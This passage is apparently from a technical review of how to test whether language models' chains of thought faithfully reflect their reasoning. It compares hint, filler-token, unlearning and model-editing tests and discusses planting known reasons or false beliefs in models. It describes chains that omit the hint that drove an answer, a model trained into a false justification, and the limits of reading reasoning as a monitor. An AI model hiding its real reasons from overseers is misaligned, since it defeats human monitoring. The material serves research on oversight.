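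*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness to a reader from its faithfulness, and NSG seems to measure a mixture of the two. A model might respond to hundreds of small associations and still behave roughly as though it followed the rule "older patients are at higher risk." Stating that rule would help people predict the model's answers even if nothing in the model corresponded to it.

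### FUR against added mistakes

Tutek and colleagues ran FUR and the added-mistake test on the same questions. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of chains where unlearning a step changed the answer, and the second is the percentage where adding a mistake to a step did.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 39.6 / 16.2 | 64.4 / 31.1 | 40.0 / 31.6 | 39.1 / 27.6 |
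| OpenBookQA | 44.3 / 18.0 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 46.2 / 38.5 |
| Sports | 29.3 / 30.0 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 54.0 / 52.2 |
| StrategyQA | 30.7 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 48.3 | 48.2 / 30.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 68.5 / 25.0 | 85.7 / 32.9 | 44.4 / 30.3 | 29.1 / 31.9 |

FUR's rate averages 50%, compared with 35% for added mistakes. Added mistakes changed more answers than FUR in five of the 20 combinations, but in four of those the difference is under three points. The fifth is Phi-3 mini on StrategyQA, one of the settings where FUR's edits were weakest.

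From these results, Tutek and colleagues suggest that text tests may underestimate how faithful chains of thought are. But a test that changes more answers isn't necessarily more accurate, and the comparison didn't subtract the flips that irrelevant edits cause. With those flips subtracted, on the four datasets where Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured them, FUR finds fewer faithful chains than the text test does. For Llama 3 8B, FUR changes 14% of answers, while adding mistakes changes 24%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures are 22% and 48%.

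Tests that add mistakes to the reasoning also need a control. Paraphrasing is a rough one because it changes the wording but not the meaning. Tutek and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed only about 2% of the two Llama models' answers on these datasets. The control isn't matched, because they added a mistake to each step in turn, which gives a long chain of reasoning more chances to change the answer. Still, these models seem much less sensitive to harmless rewording than to irrelevant weight edits.

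This doesn't make adding mistakes the better test of whether a model's knowledge drove its answer, because the model may just be following the edited step. The two percentages measure different things, so neither is a benchmark for the other.

### Chains that leave out the hint

Zaman and Srivastava ran other tests on chains that the hint test had classed as unfaithful. The table combines their results for three datasets and three kinds of hint. The last two columns show how many chains each test classed as faithful, out of those it could assess.

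| Model | Chains that didn't credit the hint | Faithful by filler tokens | Faithful by FUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |

The 77% for Llama 3 8B covers under 5% of its chains, largely because the model often wrote nothing usable after reading a hint.

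The two tests also cover mostly different chains. A chain passes the filler-token test if the model stops giving the hinted answer when dots replace its reasoning. FUR can assess a chain only if the model gives the hinted answer without any reasoning. The prompts differ slightly, but few chains can meet both conditions, so the table's results for one test don't confirm its results for the other.

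FUR's high rates probably overstate faithfulness here. Unlearning changed 44% of Llama 3 8B's answers on OpenBookQA without a hint, and 13 of 15 with the professor's hint. The model wouldn't have given the hinted answer otherwise, so almost any disturbance might send it back to its first choice. The unlearning also runs on text that includes the hint, so the edit could weaken the model's response to the hint itself. FUR would then class a chain as faithful because the edit disrupted an influence that the chain never mentioned. Running irrelevant edits on the same hinted questions would show how often this happens.

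### Is leaving out a cause unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that such chains of thought are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model's computation is spread over many components and any explanation in ordinary language has to compress it. They also offer two pieces of evidence.

The first comes from sampling. They had each model write 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains credits the hint. If $n$ sampled chains switch to the hinted answer and $c$ of those credit it, the estimate is

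$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

This reached almost 0.9 with 16 chains for Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint. They take the rise as a sign that the model's reasoning involves the hint even when a particular chain doesn't show it.

But repeated sampling alone could produce a rise like this. In the original test, with one chain per question, Gemma credited the professor in about 18% of cases. If every new chain independently had that chance, the probability that at least one of 16 credits the professor would be $1 - 0.82^{16} \approx 0.96$, and the observed figure is no higher. Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck wouldn't explain why the curves for the metadata and black-square hints stayed almost flat. But a rate close to zero would also produce a flat curve. Someone using the model also normally reads only one chain.

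The second piece of evidence is stronger. Let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the chain written after it. They split the hint's influence into a direct and an indirect effect:

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the model reads the reasoning it wrote with a hint, but not the hint itself. With the professor's hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every dataset, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the written reasoning influences the answer and isn't only a justification added afterwards.

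That still leaves open why the model wrote that reasoning. In one of their examples, a chain of thought written with a hint reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be clear of obstacles. Text like this can push the model towards the hinted answer, so in a sense the model uses it, but the model only wrote it because of the hint.

No chain of thought could list every influence on an answer, but the hint test only includes cases where the hint changed the answer, so a chain that omits the hint leaves out a decisive cause. Anyone who took that chain as the full explanation would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. If the purpose is to catch a model being influenced by something it shouldn't be, this omission is a serious failure.

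FUR can't settle this dispute, because a chain could pass FUR and fail the hint test, or the reverse. FUR tests whether the model relies on the reasoning in the chain, while the hint test checks whether the chain mentions one known influence.

### Training on one test and measuring with another

Sun and colleagues looked for a connection between the two kinds of test by training models to do better on each. They sampled 40 chains per question, scored them with one test, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring chain and, in some runs, away from the lowest-scoring one. Then they measured the trained model with the other tests. For FUR they used ff-cont, the share of steps that flip the answer when unlearned.

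The evidence that either training target transfers more reliably is weak, although Sun and colleagues conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable one. Training on a corrupted-reasoning test raised ff-cont in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on ff-cont raised text scores, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 (85%). The second count leaves out one version of Llama 3.1 8B, in which training on ff-cont lowered four of the five text scores. Including it gives 48 of 60 (80%), slightly below the 83% for training on the corrupted-reasoning test.

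There is better evidence that each kind of training tends to improve the other score, but this needn't mean that the models became more faithful. Suppose training made a model less sure of its direct answers. Replacing its chain of thought with dots would then lower the answer's probability further, and unlearning would flip more answers because more of them would be near ties, so both scores would rise. This might be why training on filler tokens gave about 80% of the improvement that training on ff-cont itself gave. Control edits would help to rule this out, but Sun and colleagues ran none.

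Out of 40 chains, FUR and the text tests picked the same one as best 15% to 25% of the time, compared with 2.5% if each had picked at random. They still disagreed on most questions, and the chains that improved most on ff-cont were largely different from those that improved most on the text tests.

One example shows how training on a text score can go wrong. A model was asked which wheel would stop a car quickest. It first reasoned that dry brake pads give the most friction, but then chose the option with wet pads. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose wet pads again. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning now matched the answer, but only because the model had replaced a true reason with a false one. The text score can't distinguish whether the false belief drove the new answer or was just a better-fitting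 excuse.

### Which test to use

In the table below, a false positive means a test counts an explanation as faithful when it isn't, and a false negative is the reverse. The times are Sun and colleagues' averages per question on one graphics card.

| Method | Question it can answer | Access needed | Cost | Main false positive | Main false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text: hints and edited questions | Does the explanation mention what changed the answer? | Text only | A few runs and a judge | The model mentions any odd insertion | The judge misses a mention |
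| Text: corrupted reasoning | Does the answer depend on the written text? | Text only | 0.04 to 5 seconds | The model follows a mistake about a fact it hadn't used | The model recovers the fact from its weights or from later steps |
| Text: prediction | Does the explanation help people foresee other answers? | Text only | Several runs and predictor models | Any sensible explanation would help | The model's answers vary at random |
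| Unlearning | Does the direct answer need what a step expresses? | Weights | About 20 minutes | The edit damages the model | The fact survives, or the model has another route |
| Model editing | Does the answer follow a changed fact? | Weights | One edit per fact, plus checks | The edit changes more than the fact | The new fact doesn't carry over to other questions |
| Activation interventions | Did this internal state affect this answer? | Activations | One run to thousands | Any similar disturbance would do the same | The edit misses where the model represents the fact |

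Outsiders can use only the text tests on a closed model, and the best test depends on their concern. If the concern is a known bias, such as a patient's sex affecting a diagnosis, they can test for it directly by editing the question. FUR would be a poor choice here even with full access to the model, because a biased model may never mention the patient's sex in its reasoning. If the concern is that users will misjudge how the model behaves in general, the prediction test comes closest to measuring that.

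Corrupted reasoning is better suited to long chains of thought, because the model may well need its written steps and FUR would have to exclude many of the questions. FUR also takes about 300 times as long as adding a mistake and nearly 30,000 times as long as using filler tokens. Contextual faithfulness is often the more relevant property for judging whether reading a model's reasoning is a useful way to monitor it.

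Unlearning is worth the extra work when testing whether a model relies on a particular piece of knowledge that it could supply without being told. However, the test needs control edits, and without them a test that changes only the text may well be more informative.

When a stated reason is a single clear fact, model editing has an advantage over unlearning: testers can predict the new answer, not just that it will change. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks who was US president when the first compact discs came out. If editing the model to place their invention in the 1790s switches its answer from Reagan to Washington, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since it could have produced any of the other options. This advantage disappears on yes-or-no questions, which have only one other answer. It also depends on the edit carrying over from the edited sentence to other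 uses of the date, which often doesn't happen.

Activation interventions are best for finding out how a model reached a particular answer, especially when a weight edit has left several possible explanations and the researcher has a specific hypothesis about where in the model to look.

Using a text test and a weight edit on the same question can show more than either alone. If deleting the compact disc step leaves the answer at No, but cleanly unlearning the date flips the direct answer, the model probably relies on the date but doesn't have to write it down. If changing the written date flips the answer, but removing the date from the weights doesn't, the model follows its text, but the date may have played no part in its direct answer. Published comparisons mostly report a separate average for each test, so readers can't tell how often each pattern occurs.

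## Can models with planted reasons show which tests work?

Text tests and weight edits often give conflicting results for the same chain of thought. Comparing their scores can't show which is right, because nobody knows the true reason behind an ordinary answer. Researchers can get around this by changing a model so that they know its reason, then checking whether a test detects it. The main study to do this with model editing evaluated only text tests, and most of them did little better than chance. It didn't include FUR, and its design would need several changes to evaluate an unlearning test fairly.

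### Grading without planted reasons

Even a careful causal test is hard to interpret when the model's actual reasons are unknown. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) ablates the concepts that a model's chain of thought shares with its direct answer, and measures how far the answer's probability falls. The drop varies a lot between layers and is largest in the middle-to-late ones. The model may rely on those concepts most in these layers, or ablation may do more damage there.

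*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses experts to label chains of thought by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The experts can catch a chain whose steps don't lead to its answer, but a fluent post-hoc explanation may show no such signs. Jacovi and Goldberg object to human raters for this reason.

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) gets better labels by using tasks where the output reveals which intermediate computations must have produced it. The paper labels 3,066 chains from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most of the tests it grades performed near chance. The best test for whole chains scored 0.70, meaning it had a 70% chance of rating a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one, while guessing would score 0.5. A different test did best on single steps, with 0.59, and neither test kept its advantage in the other setting. This is probably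 the strongest evidence against trusting current tests, but the method works only on tasks whose outputs reveal how the model produced them, and a "No" to the compact disc question doesn't reveal that.

Researchers can also produce unfaithful chains deliberately. Human annotators found only 221 unfaithful chains from the two models studied in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), so the researchers had seven models either solve maths problems or justify an answer given in the prompt. The models' activations differed detectably between the two cases in all seven models, but the difference was smallest in those trained to imitate a reasoning model. However, every chain in this set ended in the correct answer, so the set resembles only some of the unfaithful chains found in practice.

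### Writing a new fact into the weights

Model editing can create a known reason directly. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Rihanna, occupation, singer). It changes "singer" to "lawyer" roughly as follows.

1. Activation patching identifies a range of feed-forward layers that matter for recalling facts.
2. With the weights frozen, an optimiser searches for a change to the model's internal vector at "Rihanna" that makes "lawyer" the likely next word after "Rihanna works as a".
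3. MEMIT changes the second feed-forward matrix in each layer of the range, so that reading "Rihanna" now produces this change. Each layer supplies part of it.

For one layer, let $a$ be the activations that enter the second matrix at "Rihanna", and $r$ the vector that the layer should add to its usual output. Treating vectors as columns, MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ to the matrix that minimises

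$$\|\Delta a - r\|^2 + \sum_j \|\Delta a_j\|^2,$$

where the $a_j$ are activations from ordinary text. The first term asks for the new fact and the second penalises changes to everything else. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = r\,a^{\top}(C + aa^{\top})^{-1} = \frac{r\,a^{\top}C^{-1}}{1+q}, \qquad C = \sum_j a_j a_j^{\top}, \quad q = a^{\top}C^{-1}a.$$

At "Rihanna", the output therefore changes by $\frac{q}{1+q}\,r$, which is nearly all of $r$ when $q$ is large. For any other activations $a'$, it changes by

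$$\Delta a' = \frac{a^{\top}C^{-1}a'}{1+q}\,r.$$

This formula explains two common problems. If another singer's name produces activations similar to Rihanna's, the edit also makes the model slightly more likely to call that singer a lawyer. And a question about "the singer of *Umbrella*" may not produce activations like $a$ at any of the edited layers, so the model may answer as if it had not been edited.

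In-context editing imitates a weight edit through the prompt. It puts a line such as "New Fact: Rihanna is a lawyer" before the question and tells the model to use it. The new fact can be any sentence, whereas MEMIT needs a subject, relation and object. But the weights stay the same, so the new fact exists only in the prompt.

### Two models with the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used these edits to build Causal Diagnosticity, a benchmark they present in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. One example asks whether Rihanna is a singer. They edit one copy of a model to encode that she is a researcher and another to encode that she is a lawyer, and both copies answer No. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should then be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, although both give the same answer to the same question.

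A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. If $F(x, e; M)$ is the score that a test gives explanation $e$ for model $M$'s answer to question $x$, its diagnosticity over $N$ pairs is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x_i, e_i; M_i) > F(x_i, \bar e_i; M_i)\right],$$

where $e_i$ is the faithful explanation and $\bar e_i$ the unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. Ties seem to count as half, since tests that can only say "faithful" or "unfaithful" score almost exactly 0.5.

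The benchmark has four tasks:

- **FactCheck** has yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- **Analogy** asks, for example, which country goes with Yaoundé as Japan goes with Tokyo. If the model takes Osaka to be Japan's capital, the answer is still Cameroon, but only because each is a city in its country.
- **Object Counting** might ask how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, so the answer is still two.
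- **Multi-hop** changes one fact in a StrategyQA question without changing the answer. For instance, moving Sean Connery's birthplace to India or Germany still puts it far from the Washington Monument.

The main results use in-context edits and synthetic explanations, which come from templates or GPT-4o instead of the model under test. Each cell lists the score for Qwen 2.5 7B, followed by the score for Gemma 2 9B. The scores come from the published version and differ from those in the first preprint.

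| Test | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
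| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Predicting answers, post-hoc | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler-token test did best overall, scoring from 0.56 to 0.89, and was the only test to score above chance on every task with both models. On the multi-hop questions, most of the other scores were close to 0.5. With 200 pairs, anything between about 0.43 and 0.57 could easily be chance.

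A score far below 0.5 means that a test systematically prefers the unfaithful explanation. In a separate comparison of model sizes, paraphrasing scored 0.12 on Object Counting with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, while filler tokens scored 0.94. A large drop in the answer's probability counts as evidence for an explanation in one test and against it in the other. If both tests mostly measure how strongly an explanation pushes the model towards its answer, one will tend to fail where the other succeeds.

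### What the winning test detected

Filler tokens may have won for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. The test replaces the explanation with dots and measures how far the probability of the answer $y$ falls:

$$F(e) = p(y \mid x, e) - p(y \mid x, \text{dots}).$$

Zaman and Srivastava originally replaced every character with three dots, but they also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single short filler. In that version, the second term is the same for both explanations in a pair. If both lead to the same answer, it cancels:

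$$F(e) - F(\bar e) = p(y \mid x, e) - p(y \mid x, \bar e).$$

The dots then make no difference, and the test picks whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. This fits the results on FactCheck and Analogy, where Qwen's scores were identical to three decimal places whether the filler was dots, stars, dashes or dollar signs. The scores were also higher than in the original version, reaching 0.95 on FactCheck.

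An in-context edit adds a statement to the prompt, such as that Rihanna is a lawyer. An explanation that calls her a researcher contradicts the prompt, so it isn't surprising that the model becomes less confident. The test detects this contradiction, which is useful, but ordinary unfaithful explanations often don't contradict anything. The date of the compact disc, the date of sound recording and a habit learned from quiz questions are all compatible with the rest of a model's knowledge about Washington. It is difficult to find out which of them the model used, and no pair in this benchmark tests that.

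The winning score also depends heavily on the set-up. All of these figures are for filler tokens with Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Set-up | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| One short filler | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Version trained to follow instructions | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| MEMIT instead of in-context edits | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not tested |
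| Explanations written by the model | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

When the model wrote its own explanations, the filler-token test fell to chance on all four tasks and paraphrasing scored highest. Zaman and Srivastava found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of explanation across all the tests together. They also found that, on Analogy and Object Counting, the model's own explanations often failed to reflect the edit. In those cases neither explanation in the pair may have been faithful, so the low scores could be due to the pairs rather than the tests. Still, a test of self-explanations has to work on the explanations that models write.

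### Did the edits plant the intended reason?

The benchmark assumes that the edited fact is the model's reason. Only FactCheck provides direct evidence of this, because its edits should change the answer from Yes to No. In the other three tasks, the correct answer is the same before and after the edit, so a model could, for example, answer No without using Connery's new birthplace.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring perplexity, expecting the edited model to assign lower perplexity to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all pairs on FactCheck. The share was lower on Multi-hop and Object Counting, and lowest on Analogy, where it was below half. They suggest that the Analogy edits conflicted with facts the models had learned too strongly, such as capital cities. If so, many of the "faithful" explanations on that task were unfaithful, and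 CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 there is not evidence that it works.

Passing this check doesn't prove much either. After an in-context edit, the faithful explanation repeats words from the prompt, which makes it more predictable even if the model didn't use the fact.

MEMIT avoids that problem and did better than in-context editing on the perplexity check for Analogy and Object Counting, but its success rate on FactCheck fell by nearly half. The new rate is close to the 50% that a useless edit would give, since an unedited model should favor neither "lawyer" nor "researcher". It is therefore unsurprising that filler tokens scored 0.50 on FactCheck. They also scored 0.50 on Object Counting, which is more worrying because MEMIT's edits had passed the check more often there than the in-context ones. The earlier success on Object Counting may well have depended on having the fact in the prompt.

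The choice of model may have made editing harder, because MEMIT changes only feed-forward layers, and Choe and colleagues found that early attention layers matter more for recalling facts in Qwen-based models.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Edits often change the answer to one question without changing the answers that should follow from it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) tested ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, on GPT-2 XL. The model gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of questions that combined it with another fact. The paper calls these "orphaned facts". Its method, which edits the pathways that carry a fact as well as the place where the fact seems to be stored, narrowed the gap from 49 points to about 25.

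*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why edited models can fail questions that take several steps. The model may work out an intermediate result too late, after the layers that could have used it. Edits to later layers generalise poorly to other questions. The model may also overuse the new fact, answering "lawyer" to a question that merely mentions Rihanna. Making the same edit in more than one place raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, a 96% improvement, which implies a starting accuracy of about 16%. The extra edits also made the model less fluent and affected more unrelated facts.

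The third cause is particularly bad for grading because a model that outputs "lawyer" whenever it sees "Rihanna" will seem to have the planted reason, and will even write explanations that cite it, without using it to reach the answer. Edits can also do wider damage, as MEMIT did in the PISCES experiments. The usual scores for edits can miss such failures. *CRANE* (2026) found that existing editing methods failed on models that reason about images as well as text, and that standard scores missed this because they don't measure the reasoning.

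A successful edit also doesn't show where the model originally stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that where a fact appears to be stored is a poor guide to the best place to edit it, so researchers were wrong to treat a successful edit as confirmation that they had found the right layer. An edit can override a fact from elsewhere in the network. The planted "lawyer" may therefore reach the answer by a route that no ordinary fact takes, and a test that detects it might still miss ordinary reasons.

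Training on documents seems to plant facts more deeply. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to plant 24 false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit (a recent relative of MEMIT), and further training on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false belief was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used this belief, they asked it for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

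AlphaEdit did badly throughout. The prompted model used the false claims in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged, and its activations represented them differently from things it believed. Training on documents usually produced beliefs that affected related tasks and survived a four-turn debate, but it worked less well for blatant falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

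A benchmark should probably plant obscure, believable facts rather than obvious falsehoods about well-known subjects, such as false claims about Rihanna's career or the claim that the compact disc dates from the 1780s.

### Preferences with known weights

Researchers can also train in a way of deciding instead of a fact. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. Each attribute got a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth prefers condo A to condo B if

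$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i (a_i - b_i) > 0,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the condos' rescaled values for attribute $i$. The models trained on 50 example choices per decision-maker and never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated how heavily each attribute counted in each model's new choices and asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each one. The table shows the correlations between the estimates and the models' answers.

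| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights behind the choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights behind the choices and reported weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, with reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense about condos can't explain the result. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained in. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

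This built on work by Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained to be risk-seeking, for example, could then describe themselves that way. Before either study, *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions after researchers changed that behaviour.

These results are more encouraging than Eftekharizadeh's, where models almost never credited the expert whose opinion had swayed them. But Plunkett and colleagues asked the models for a number for each of five named attributes, so they couldn't leave one out. A correlation of 0.54 also means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues add that the models may not have introspected at all. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught them to describe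 Macbeth's tastes without drawing on whatever produces their choices.

For grading tests, the useful part is the known weights. They supply what Causal Diagnosticity lacks, which is a reason that the model knows about and barely uses. Here is an invented choice between two condos:

| Attribute | Weight | A minus B | Contribution to choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | 80 | 0.4 | 32 |
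| Natural light | −20 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Walkability | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Floor area | −30 | 0.2 | −6 |
| Quiet | 10 | −0.3 | −3 |

The total is 17.5, so Macbeth chooses A. "A is in a much more walkable area" would be a true and plausible explanation, but without walkability the total would be 13 and Macbeth would still choose A. Without ceiling height, the total falls to −14.5 and the choice changes to B. A good test should therefore react to a sentence about ceilings and not to one about walkability.

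FUR might miss a planted reason. Unlearning the sentence "Macbeth cares most about high ceilings" could stop the model from saying it without changing the model's choices, because training taught the model to make those choices but not to state the rule behind them. It would be fair to count this as a failure, since ordinary chains of thought may also describe habits that the model never learned as statements.

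### Planting a fault in the reasoning

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, planted known faults instead of known reasons. They trained versions of OLMo 3 7B Think to write reasoning in a code, to write reasoning about an unrelated task, or to write reasoning when the prompt had already supplied the answer. They then checked whether three text tests could tell these versions apart. One test, called Necessity, compares the answer's probability with the chain of thought, $p$, and without it, $p_0$:

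$$\text{Nec} = \frac{\log p - \log p_0}{-(\log p + \log p_0)}.$$

If the chain raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the score is 0.91. If it makes no difference, the score is 0.

The tests identified the planted faults, but the labels are less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues argue that the chain of thought can't contribute to the answer when the prompt supplies it. But a model could read the answer from the prompt, work it out in the chain, or do both, in which case the answer is overdetermined. They also acknowledge that nobody has a true label for healthy reasoning, so they trained their "healthy" version on verified reasoning and assume it is sound.

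These versions wouldn't be much use for grading FUR, which excludes questions where the model's direct answer differs from its reasoned one. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which a small Qwen model got under 20% right without a chain of thought and over 90% with one, so the two answers would differ on most questions.

### Grading an unlearning test

Causal Diagnosticity can grade any test that scores a supplied explanation. FUR could be used as such a test because it can unlearn a sentence regardless of who wrote it. But the fact would have to be planted in the model's weights. If it were planted in context, the prompt would still supply the fact after every attempt to unlearn it.

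MEMIT would put the fact in the weights, but it would make the test too easy for FUR because both methods change the second feed-forward matrix. Training on documents is better, though Deeb and Roger found that unlearning removes facts learned in fine-tuning more easily than facts from pretraining. The best option may be to train a small model from scratch with the chosen facts in its pretraining data.

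Before running FUR, the researchers would need to confirm that the model uses the planted fact. The model should answer related questions correctly in the direct-answer format, and its answer to the test question should change in a copy trained on a different fact. Some copies should have a second planted fact that is enough to produce the answer by itself, and some should store a relevant fact without using it to answer. Without these copies, the grading would leave out the cases where unlearning tests are most likely to give wrong results.

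The pair of edited models also offers a good control for damage. Suppose one model holds that a little-known singer is a lawyer and another that she is a researcher, and both deny that she sings. The researcher unlearns each sentence in each model and records ff-soft, the fall in the probability of No. With invented numbers:

| Model | Unlearn "lawyer" | Unlearn "researcher" |
|---|---|---|
| Holds that she is a lawyer | 0.40 | 0.15 |
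| Holds that she is a researcher | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the rows' differences:

$$(0.40 - 0.15) - (0.20 - 0.35) = 0.40.$$

Unlearning one sentence might do more damage in both models, or one model might be more fragile whichever sentence it unlearns. These differences would cancel out as long as their effects simply add up. One bias would remain, because each model assigns a lower probability to the sentence it doesn't believe, so unlearning that sentence may change its weights more. The edits should therefore change the weights by similar amounts.

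The grading should use both ff-soft, which measures changes in probability, and ff-hard, which records only whether the answer changed. In Causal Diagnosticity, filler tokens scored 0.83 on FactCheck with the first kind of measure but 0.50 with the second. The grading should also use enough pairs to keep the standard error small. For a score near 0.5, the standard error is 0.035 with 200 pairs and 0.016 with 1,000.

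Such an experiment would make FUR's existing results much easier to interpret. With $s$ and $q$ again as the shares of faithful and unfaithful chains that flip, the earlier formula for the flip rate $h$ gives the true share of faithful chains:

$$f = \frac{h - q}{s - q}.$$

For Llama 3 8B, $h$ is about 36%. Nobody has measured $s$ or $q$, but both could be measured using planted reasons. Suppose $q$ is 22%, which is the flip rate for irrelevant sentences. If FUR detects 70% of faithful chains, about 30% of the model's chains are faithful. If it detects only 40%, about 78% are. Rates from planted reasons would apply to ordinary answers only if FUR is about as good at erasing planted facts as it is at erasing facts the model learned on its own.
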